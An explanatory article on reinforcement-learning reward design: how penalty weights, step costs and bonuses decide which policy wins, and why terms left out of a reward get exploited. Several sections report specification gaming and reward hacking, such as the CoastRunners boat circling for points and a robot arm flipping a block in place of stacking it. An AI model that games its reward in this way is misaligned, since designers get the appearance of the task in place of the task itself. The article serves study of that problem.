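# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how penalty weights shape behaviour and why unpenalised terms are exploited

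## Rewards, terms and weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. Engineers use it to train walking robots, control simulated traffic and adjust language models after their first training on text. Reward design means choosing the score. Most tasks involve several things, some wanted and some unwanted, so a designer usually measures each one separately, multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The weights determine how much of one thing the trained program will give up to get more of another.

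### The parts of a reinforcement-learning task

For a robot that carries parcels across an office building, the agent is the control program and the environment is the building and everything in it. At any moment the environment is in some state, which includes the robot's position, its battery charge and the positions of nearby people. The agent picks an action, such as turning left or speeding up. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one trip from the loading dock to the recipient's door.

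The agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one picks at random with fixed probabilities. The return is the total reward over an episode. Many designers also apply a discount, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

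With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as a collision now. With $\gamma = 1$, both count the same. Because people move unpredictably, the same policy earns different returns on different days, so it is trained to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

### Return as a weighted sum of totals

Suppose the robot's reward has three terms. The first, $f_1$, is progress: the number of metres by which the remaining distance to the door shrinks in that step. The second, $f_2$, is the energy used, in kilojoules, and the third, $f_3$, is the number of collisions. With $n$ terms in general, the reward at each step is

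$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n .$$

Progress gets a positive weight. Energy and collisions are penalties, so their weights are negative, and engineers call $w_3 = -20$ a penalty weight of 20. Some designers keep every weight positive and put the minus sign in the term instead, which gives the same reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) point out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function fits the formula, because the reward itself can serve as one of the terms.

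The same formula holds for whole episodes. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $f_{i,t}$ for the value of term $i$ at step $t$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i f_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i F_i(\pi).$$

The middle step swaps the two sums and moves the weights outside the average, which is valid because the weights are constants that don't depend on the policy or the environment. $F_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of term $i$ under the policy, with any discount applied. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights.

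A short list of totals can therefore represent even a complicated policy in the calculation. The figures below are invented and undiscounted. They cover three ways of crossing a building whose shortest route runs through a crowded lobby.

| Policy | Progress (m) | Energy (kJ) | Collisions per trip | Return at weights 1, −0.5, −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round the lobby | 100 | 70 | 0 | 65 |
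| Through the lobby, slowing for people | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Through the lobby without slowing | 100 | 38 | 3 | 21 |

The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. Here, one collision lowers the return as much as 40 kJ of energy use. The second policy wins because it uses 30 kJ less than the detour, which adds 15 to its return, while its extra half a collision subtracts only 10. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the weights are market prices. A mining company's policies yield different expected quantities of several minerals, whose prices per kilo change from day to day. Each policy's expected quantities stay the same, but its value changes with the prices. Anyone who has recorded a policy's total for each term can therefore calculate its return under new weights without running new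 trials. However, this calculation can't identify the best policy under the new weights, because that may be one whose totals nobody has measured.

All this depends on addition. A term can be nonlinear within a single step, such as the square of the robot's speed, and its totals still add up. Problems arise when the designer cares about a nonlinear function of the totals. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a score that measures how far two totals fall short of a target of 3 each. If one step yields 0 and 3 and the next yields 3 and 0, the totals meet the target and score 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. A designer who cares whether a trip had any collision, but not how many, has a preference of this kind, and no fixed penalty per collision expresses it exactly.

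### Why only ratios matter

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number $c$ multiplies every policy's return by $c$. At weights of 10, −5 and −200, the three policies above score 650, 700 and 210, in the same order as before. The absolute size of a weight therefore doesn't determine which behaviour the reward favours. Whether a penalty of 200 is harsh depends on how much reward a metre of progress earns. Because the scale is arbitrary, Roijers and colleagues adopt the convention that all weights are positive and sum to 1.

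*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem of Skalse and Abate that only three changes to a reward are sure to preserve the ranking of all policies. The first is scaling the whole reward by a positive constant. The second is potential shaping, which adds a bonus that depends in a particular way on the states before and after each action. The third redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. None of these alters the relative weights of the terms. Altering those weights changes which policy ranks first only when a weight passes a value at which two policies tie.

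Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions (entropy) so that the agent keeps exploring. Results in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) imply that the scale of the reward matters for these algorithms, not only the ratios between weights. For example, in a one-step task with two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and a bonus with a weight of 1, the resulting policy picks the better action about 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing the bonus raises this to over 99.99%. The rule about ratios still holds if the bonus is counted as another term with its own weight, because scaling up only the other weights reduces the bonus's relative weight.

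### A term left out has weight zero

If the designer of the delivery robot forgets the collision term, the reward is $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, the same as if the term were kept with $w_3 = 0$. The three policies now score 65, 80 and 81, with the highest score going to the robot that does not slow for people. It saves 2 kJ per trip over the more careful one and causes two and a half more collisions. The reward gives collisions no weight, rather than favouring them, so any saving on a penalised term, however small, is enough to decide which policy scores higher.

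*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one whose reward deliberately omits a penalty. In a puzzle modelled on the game Sokoban, the agent must reach a goal with a box in the way, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A separate performance score, which does not affect the reward, equals the reward minus 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. The agent cannot retrieve the box from either position.

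Leaving a term out of a reward does not always cause harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean any of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward omits the kitchen and gives 1 for each of the other two rooms, no set of clean rooms that scores strictly higher is strictly worse for the owner. If it also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the latter. The paper's rough rule is that omissions are safe as long as the omitted terms together matter less than any single term that remains. The risk grows with the number of omissions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward drives the designer's real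 objective arbitrarily low.

### Proxy reward, true reward and specification gaming

The owner's valuation of the rooms and the robot's reward are different functions. The first is a true reward, which would express what the designer wants, and the second is a proxy reward, which the agent trains on. For a delivery robot, the true reward might exist only as a set of judgements the designer would make if asked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes current practice for language models, where nobody observes the true objective directly and developers build the proxy from human ratings, ratings by other models, or programs that check answers. The survey counts a reward as misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outcomes. A proxy that doubles every weight in the true reward is therefore not misspecified, because the order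 stays the same.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy without achieving what the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended, and note that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses.

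Reward hacking became part of the AI safety research agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper traced two of its five practical problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, to a wrong objective function. In its account, side effects arise when an objective covers one task and omits the rest of the environment. A robot rewarded only for moving a box, for example, will probably knock over a vase in its path. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits an easy solution that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

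Skalse and colleagues later gave the idea a mathematical form. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the other. This is very hard to avoid if the agent may use any stochastic policy, because mixing policies can produce any list of term totals between those of the originals. Two sets of weights with different ratios always disagree about some small trade-off between terms, which raises the total reward under one set and lowers it under the other, and some of the mixtures make that trade-off available. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks every policy equal.

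*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is far too strict to be useful, since practically every reward fails it. The objection seems right in practice. A reward fails the definition if any bad exchange exists, however unlikely training is to find it and however little harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative.

### Misweighting and omission

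A proxy's weights can be wrong in two ways, misweighting and omission. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines misweighting as the case where the proxy and the true reward contain the same terms but differ on their relative importance. Omission means that the proxy lacks a term of the true reward. The cleaning robot's reward can also be misweighted. If the robot gets 1 for each room it cleans, and the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot never gets a higher reward for a result the owner likes less. But if the owner values the kitchen at 3, the robot still gets more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen, since the other two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

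Omitting a term is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and it permits behaviour that even a weight set too low can rule out. Suppose a penalty of 100 per collision would reflect the delivery company's preferences. The detour is then the best of the three policies by a wide margin. A penalty weight of 20 is five times too low and sends the robot through the lobby, where it averages half a collision per trip. That weight still rules out the policy that does not slow down, because saving 2 kJ of energy does not nearly offset the penalty for two and a half collisions. Without the collision term, the reward would not rule out that policy.

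Pan and colleagues also list two faults that do not concern weights. A proxy may use the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. Or it may measure the right quantity over too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and congestion moves to the side streets. Both faults can overlap with omission. The highway proxy omits the side streets, and one of Pan and colleagues' examples of a wrong quantity, the reward for a simulated epidemic policy, covers health and the economy but omits political cost.

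Wrong weights and missing terms need different repairs. An engineer who suspects that a weight is wrong can change the number in the code and train again. To fix an omission, someone has to think of the missing quantity and then find a way to measure it. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could do this for every kind of damage a robot might cause in an ordinary room.

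## How a penalty weight selects a behaviour

Retraining with a higher penalty weight often produces the same behaviour as before, but a slightly larger increase may produce a very different one. Both results follow from how a weighted sum ranks policies, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose a robot can do its job in three ways. Policy A earns 10 per episode and causes 4 units of damage. Policy B is more careful, earning 8 and causing 1 unit. Policy C avoids every risky part of the job, so it earns only 5 but causes no damage. With a weight of 1 on earnings and a penalty weight of $L$ on damage, the return is $10 - 4L$ for A, $8 - L$ for B and 5 for C.

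| Penalty weight $L$ | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | B |
| 2.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5 | B |
| 4 | −6 | 4 | 5 | C |

Policy A has the highest return when $L$ is below 2/3, B when $L$ is between 2/3 and 3, and C when $L$ is above 3. The returns of A and B fall steadily as $L$ rises, but the best policy changes only at those two values.

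### The break-even weight

The penalty weight at which two policies have equal return is their break-even weight. Let one policy earn $E_1$ and cause damage $D_1$, and let a safer one earn $E_2$ and cause damage $D_2$, both of them lower. Setting the two returns equal gives

$$E_1 - L D_1 = E_2 - L D_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L^* = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{D_1 - D_2}.$$

The break-even weight between two behaviours is the earnings lost for each unit of damage avoided. Going from A to B loses 2 in earnings and avoids 3 units of damage, so the break-even weight is 2/3. Going from B to C loses 3 and avoids 1, so it is 3. A and C tie at a weight of 5/4, but the best behaviour doesn't change there, because B returns 6.75 and the other two return 5.

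Roijers and colleagues plot each policy's return against the weight as a straight line. The best available return is the upper edge of all these lines, which is made of connected straight segments. The best policy changes at $L = 2/3$, where A and B both return about 7.33. Damage drops from 4 units to 1 at that point, but the best return does not jump, so an engineer who watches only the return could miss the change.

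Raising the weight never increases the damage that the best policy causes. Suppose policy P is best at $L$ and policy Q is best at a higher weight $L'$. Then $E_P - L D_P \ge E_Q - L D_Q$ and $E_Q - L' D_Q \ge E_P - L' D_P$. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the earnings leaves $(L' - L)(D_P - D_Q) \ge 0$, so Q cannot cause more damage than P. The proof covers only the best policy at each weight, so a training run that settles on a worse policy can break the pattern.

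Behaviour jumps because the agent chooses from a limited list of candidates. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and a theorem that Roijers and colleagues cite guarantees that at least one of them is optimal for any fixed weights. If the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, the change may be gradual. For example, if driving at speed $v$ earns $v$ and causes damage $v^2/2$, the best speed under penalty weight $L$ is $1/L$, which falls smoothly as $L$ grows. A bonus for randomness also makes the switch between policies more gradual.

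### Penalties that are too small or too large

At a weight of 0.5, the penalty lowers A's return from 10 to 8, but the robot still causes as much damage as it would with no penalty. Between 2/3 and 3, the weight can more than quadruple without changing the best policy. The range is much wider for the delivery robot, for which crossing the lobby slowly is the best of three policies at any collision penalty between 0.4 and 30.

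*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same waste in experiments. It compared ways of combining several objectives in small simulated environments, and many different weight settings led to solutions that the search had already found. Das and Dennis (1997) warned engineers in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced trade-offs. In the example, trying every whole-number weight from 0 to 10 selects A once, B twice and C seven times, with B and C tied once.

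At weights above 3, the robot gives up part of its job, though C still does half of the work, measured by earnings. If the robot could avoid damage only by staying at the dock and earning nothing, B would tie with staying there at a weight of 8, and at any higher weight the best policy would be to stay there. A penalty per step or a chance to end the episode early would change that threshold. Staying at the dock would be a correct response to the reward, although it would avoid only 1 unit of damage per episode.

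A designer who can limit the terms can use break-even weights to rule out bad trade-offs before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training language-model agents to search for information. The reward adds the accuracy of the final answer, scored from 0 to 1, to a bonus for retrieving useful documents, also scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 0.25. The bonus adds at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores 0 for accuracy. But if one attempt scores 0.1 higher on accuracy and another scores 0.8 higher on retrieval, the break-even weight is 0.125, so a weight of 0.25 ranks the less accurate attempt higher.

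Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several candidate weights to 3,840 saved attempts and measured such reversals among 2,617 pairs with unequal accuracy. This check takes little compute, but it covers only the saved attempts, and a new weight may lead the agent to behaviour that none of them contains.

If a designer can specify an acceptable level of damage, some algorithms can find the penalty weight by adjusting it during training. But any method that ends up maximising a weighted sum can still only produce policies that are optimal for some weight.

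### A trade-off that no weight selects

A fourth policy, D, earns 8.5 and causes 2.5 units of damage. A earns more but causes more damage, while B and C cause less damage but earn less, so no policy beats D on both counts. Yet no weight makes D the best policy, because its return, $8.5 - 2.5L$, is higher than A's only when $L$ is above 1 and higher than B's only when $L$ is below 1/3.

Moving from A to D lowers earnings by 1.5 and avoids 1.5 units of damage, a loss of 1 per unit avoided. Moving from D to B lowers earnings by only 0.5 more and avoids another 1.5 units, a loss of 1/3 per unit. Any weight high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second, so the best policy switches directly from A to B as the weight rises.

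One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates, and it includes A, B, C and D. In a plot with damage on the horizontal axis and earnings on the vertical axis, policies with equal return lie on a straight line of slope $L$. Maximising the return means moving this line up as far as it can go while still touching an available policy. Depending on the slope, that policy is A, B or C, but never D, because D lies in a dent in the front. At 2.5 units of damage, the straight line from A to B passes through earnings of 9, while D earns only 8.5. Das and Dennis point out that weighted sums can reach every part of a front only if it is convex, meaning that it has no such dents.

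A designer may have good reason to want a policy in a dent. In another version of their mining example, Roijers and colleagues give the company three possible sites. Two each hold a single mineral, and the third holds smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but there may be no pair of prices that makes it the most valuable. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) presents a case with three decision rules, none of which dominates another, and shows that maximising weighted sums finds two of them but misses the third.

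Designers can reach D by using Tchebycheff scalarisation, which combines the terms differently. It measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal result on each term, here earnings of 10 and no damage. It then multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If earnings have a weight of 1.5 and damage has a weight of 1, the largest weighted shortfalls are 4 for A, 3 for B, 7.5 for C and 2.5 for D, so D wins. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that designers can reach every policy on the Pareto front by varying these weights.

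However, the largest shortfall is a nonlinear function of the totals, so standard algorithms, which rely on adding up rewards, no longer apply directly. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, using the largest shortfall did better than using weighted sums in one experiment and worse in another, and the coverage of both methods depended heavily on the environment.

### What randomising changes

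An agent that flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and B earns 9 and causes 2.5 units of damage on average. This mixture dominates D, so D drops off the Pareto front once the agent may randomise. Randomising also makes every point on the straight lines from A to B and from B to C available, which removes the dent. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, for discounted tasks and policies that depend only on the current state, the achievable totals form a convex shape with flat sides, and each point on its front is optimal for some set of weights.

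Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer rarely needs the whole Pareto front. If the preference is a weighted sum, or if the agent may randomise, the designer needs only the policies at the corners, here A, B and C, because mixing neighbouring corners produces any others required. The full front matters when the designer wants a set of policies to choose from, may have preferences that no weighted sum expresses, and does not let the agent randomise.

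But randomising doesn't give the penalty weight finer control. At $L = 2/3$, A, B and every mixture of the two return the same amount, so the reward doesn't favour an even mixture over one that picks A nine times out of ten. At any other weight, the best policy is pure. A designer who wants average damage of 2.5 can't get it by tuning $L$ and has to set the probabilities some other way. Qiu and colleagues make the same criticism of weighted sums, which cover the front for stochastic policies but in some situations give poor control over the result.

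The average also hides differences between episodes. Half the episodes under the coin flip cause 4 units of damage, whereas D never causes more than 2.5 if its totals are the same every time. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate, for instance, to decide a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Alternating can sometimes replace the coin flip. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1 on two terms. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two choices earns more on both terms than always making the third. A robot that followed A on odd days and B on even days would similarly match the coin flip's long-run averages without randomness, but it would still cause 4 units of damage every other day.

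### Whether one number can express every goal

A designer who prefers D could abandon weighted sums and look for another single number that expresses this preference. Researchers dispute whether such a number always exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further and propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods that keep several objectives separate solve special cases.

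In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, rather than the reverse, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They object that weighted sums miss solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no single number can represent some preferences, such as a strict priority of one objective over another. They also argue that animals have separate drives. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they take this as evidence that no single signal could combine the two.

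The objection about dents is correct for weighted sums but does not rule out other single rewards. Suppose each policy's totals are the same in every episode, and the designer regards damage up to 2.5 units as harmless and anything beyond that as unacceptable. Subtracting 10 from the earnings whenever total damage exceeds 2.5 gives A a score of 0, B 8, C 5 and D 8.5, so this single reward selects D. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is critical of the reward hypothesis, also concedes that the argument from biology, that animals have several drives, does not refute it, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the state can record which one matters more at the moment. According to the paper, the difficulty is the form that some drives take, such as a minimum that the animal must meet.

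Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replace the yes-or-no question with a list of conditions. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, though the answer may be that they are equally good.
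- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if the designer ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

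The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and together they guarantee that some numerical utility $u$ expresses the ranking. The fifth lets the designer break that utility into rewards for individual steps. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

A reasonable goal can fail this last condition. For example, a designer may care whether a trip had any collision, but not how many. After the first collision, a second makes the trip no worse, but an extra metre of progress counts as much as before. A fixed discount applied at the first collision cannot remove the penalty for the second without also reducing the value of later progress. The reward can express this goal if it depends on a record of whether a collision has already happened. The rule that selects D likewise needs a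 running total of the damage. Bowling and colleagues note that adding similar information to the state also lets a reward express goals that penalise variation in the return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward when the description of the state is fixed, and gives efficient algorithms that test whether one exists and construct it if so.

Independence is harder to repair. Suppose a designer wants the highest average earnings with average damage of no more than 2.5. C meets the limit and A does not, so the designer prefers C to A. But choosing between A and C by coin flip gives average earnings of 7.5 and average damage of 2, which meets the limit and beats C. Independence forbids this, because mixing C with a policy ranked below it should not give a better result than C alone. Szepesvári raised limits of this kind as a challenge to the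 reward hypothesis in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Bowling and colleagues later used an example with four possible histories to show that such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* counts such cases against the hypothesis, along with risk-averse tasks and tasks that concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Bowling and colleagues say their result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, since someone may hold that a ranking that violates independence is not a rational goal. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a supporter of the hypothesis has to accept that any two goods can be compared and that all goods can be measured on a common scale. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which preferences should count as goals, a question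 mathematics can't settle.

Continuity matters most for penalties, because it requires a break-even point. A designer who would accept no increase in damage, however large the earnings, has no such point and violates the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that dropping continuity turns utilities into ordered lists, in which a later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie. The paper identifies a condition under which a task needs a reward with two such entries.

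A large weight can give the same result as strict priority when the policies are known. Any $L$ above 3 selects C, as would a designer who puts avoiding damage first. The results differ if the agent discovers a policy that earns 10 and causes 0.001 units of damage, because that policy beats C at every weight below 5,000. Most designers would probably welcome the extra reward for so little damage, and a finite weight describes their goal better than strict priority does.

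Vamplew and colleagues also argue that learning about each reward term separately helps even where a single combined reward would be enough, because the agent can then adapt almost at once when the designer's priorities change. An agent that has seen only the combined reward cannot tell how much each term contributed to it.

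## Step costs, bonuses and shaping terms

Designers often charge an agent a small fixed cost for every step, so that it does not waste time, or pay it a small fixed bonus for every step it survives. Neither term seems able to favour one behaviour over another, because the agent receives the same amount at each step whatever it does. But the total depends on how many steps the episode lasts. Without discounting, a step cost of $c$ turns a policy's expected return $J$ into

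$$J - c\,\mathbb{E}[T],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, each policy loses $1{,}000c$ and the ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, a step cost penalises long episodes and a survival bonus rewards them.

### When quitting beats finishing

Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10. It can also quit, which takes 2 steps and carries a penalty of 5, or wander until a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps.

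| Reward per step | Finish | Quit | Wander | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −7 | −100 | Quit |
| −0.5 | 0 | −6 | −50 | Finish |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 | Finish |
| 0.1 | 12 | −4.8 | 10 | Finish |
| 0.2 | 14 | −4.6 | 20 | Wander |

With a step cost of $c$, finishing returns $10 - 20c$ and quitting returns $-5 - 2c$. Finishing earns 15 more but takes 18 more steps, so the break-even step cost is 15/18, or about 0.83. Above that, quitting returns more. Finishing has a negative return at every step cost above 0.5, but it remains the best choice up to 0.83 because quitting returns even less. If each step instead earns a bonus, wandering returns more than finishing once the bonus exceeds 1/8.

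With no step cost and no discount, a 90-step route to the goal returns 10, the same as the short route. Any step cost between 0 and 0.83 makes the short route better than both the longer route and quitting.

Some tasks have no such upper limit. In the mountain car problem, a standard test for learning algorithms, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. The agent receives a negative reward at every step until it reaches the top. Increasing this penalty can't make quitting attractive, because the agent can end the episode only by reaching the top.

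### Step rewards in a small grid

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a well-known example of how sensitive behaviour can be to a step reward (third edition, chapter *Making Complex Decisions*). An agent moves around a grid of four columns and three rows, starting in the bottom-left corner. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, the square directly below it is an exit worth −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every square other than the exits gives the same reward $R$, and the example uses no discount.

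| Step reward $R$ | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and accept the risk of slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from squares where the short route passes the bad exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

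According to the chapter, six other policies are best in other ranges of the step reward. When the step reward is between −0.0221 and 0, an agent beside the bad exit repeatedly walks into a wall, because each bump carries almost no penalty and a sideways slip can move the agent away from the exit but never into it.

*Exercise 17.7* in AIMA-exercises, an open collection of problems that accompanies the textbook, asks students to find all the thresholds. The hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with $R$. The slope is the expected number of steps, so each threshold is the weight at which two policies have equal value.

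One threshold can be checked by hand. From the start, the policy for $R = -0.04$ takes 6.68 steps on average and ends at the bad exit in 1.4% of episodes. The riskier policy in the second row of the table takes 6.36 steps and ends there in 2.7%. The extra bad endings lower the expected reward at the exits by 0.027, and the average trip is 0.318 steps shorter. Dividing 0.027 by 0.318 gives a threshold of 0.085 per step, which matches the textbook.

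At the harshest step costs, an agent at the start goes along the bottom row towards the bad exit because it is four moves away and the good exit is five. It ends at the bad exit about 89% of the time and saves an average of only 1.3 steps compared with the riskier policy above. The diagram of best moves in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows one exception in this range. From the square to the left of the bad exit, the agent still aims for the good one. Solving the equations for that square shows that the agent switches to the bad exit there once $R$ falls below about −1.65, slightly below the textbook's threshold.

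A step cost can also mislead an agent during training, even when it is too small to change which policy is best. Hahsler's *MDP* simulates a version of the grid with a step cost of 0.04 and a limit of 100 moves. One randomly chosen policy used all 100 moves in each of 1,000 episodes, for a return of −4 each time, while the best policy averaged 0.74. Entering the bad exit carries a penalty of only 1, so an agent that has not yet found the good exit can improve its return by learning to enter the bad one.

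### Survival bonuses and early termination

When $R$ is positive in the grid, the agent can collect an infinite return by never leaving. Discounting makes the return finite but may not remove the incentive to stay. A bonus $b$ at every step forever is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, so an agent about to reach a goal worth 10 earns a higher return by staying away if $b$ exceeds $10(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus just over 0.1 is enough.

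A survival bonus causes no such conflict when survival is the whole task. In cart-pole, another standard test, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. It earns 1 for each step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays within bounds, and the episode ends when either condition fails.

The effect of ending an episode early depends on the reward the agent would have received afterwards. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.5 per step for progress and loses 0.7 for energy, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. Walking to the end gives a return of −200, while falling after 10 steps gives −2. Termination therefore encourages falling, though the designer may have meant it as a punishment, because the robot avoids 990 steps of losses.

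Adding a survival bonus of 1 per step changes the returns for walking and falling to 800 and 8, so falling is no longer the better option. However, if standing still incurs an energy penalty of only 0.1 per step, it returns 900 and beats walking. No survival bonus can change that, because walking and standing last equally long. The designer has to change the other weights, for example by raising the progress reward above 0.6 per step. Ending episodes to enforce a safety limit raises the same difficulty, because the severity of the punishment depends on all the other reward terms.

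Time limits affect behaviour as well. In *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent that starts in the third square of the bottom row and has only three steps must go straight up past the bad exit to have any chance of reaching the good one. With 100 steps, it has time to take the safe route. The best action in a square can therefore depend on the time remaining, so an agent that can't observe it can't always choose correctly.

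### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Goals are often so far away that an untrained agent almost never reaches them, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to teach an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their description, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent at first received a reward for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away from it. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and received a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty on the way back.

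Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal except the last. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The agent can always increase its undiscounted return by repeating this loop once more before it finishes. Raising the goal reward from 100 to 1,000 would not help, because the agent could still collect it after any number of loops.

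OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case similar to the bicycle experiments, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

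To finish the race, the boat had to leave the three targets and give up further bonuses from them. A repeatable bonus is like a survival bonus in this respect, because the agent can't collect any more of it after completing the task. Even a small bonus can add up to more than a large reward for finishing if the episode allows enough repetitions.

### Potential-based shaping

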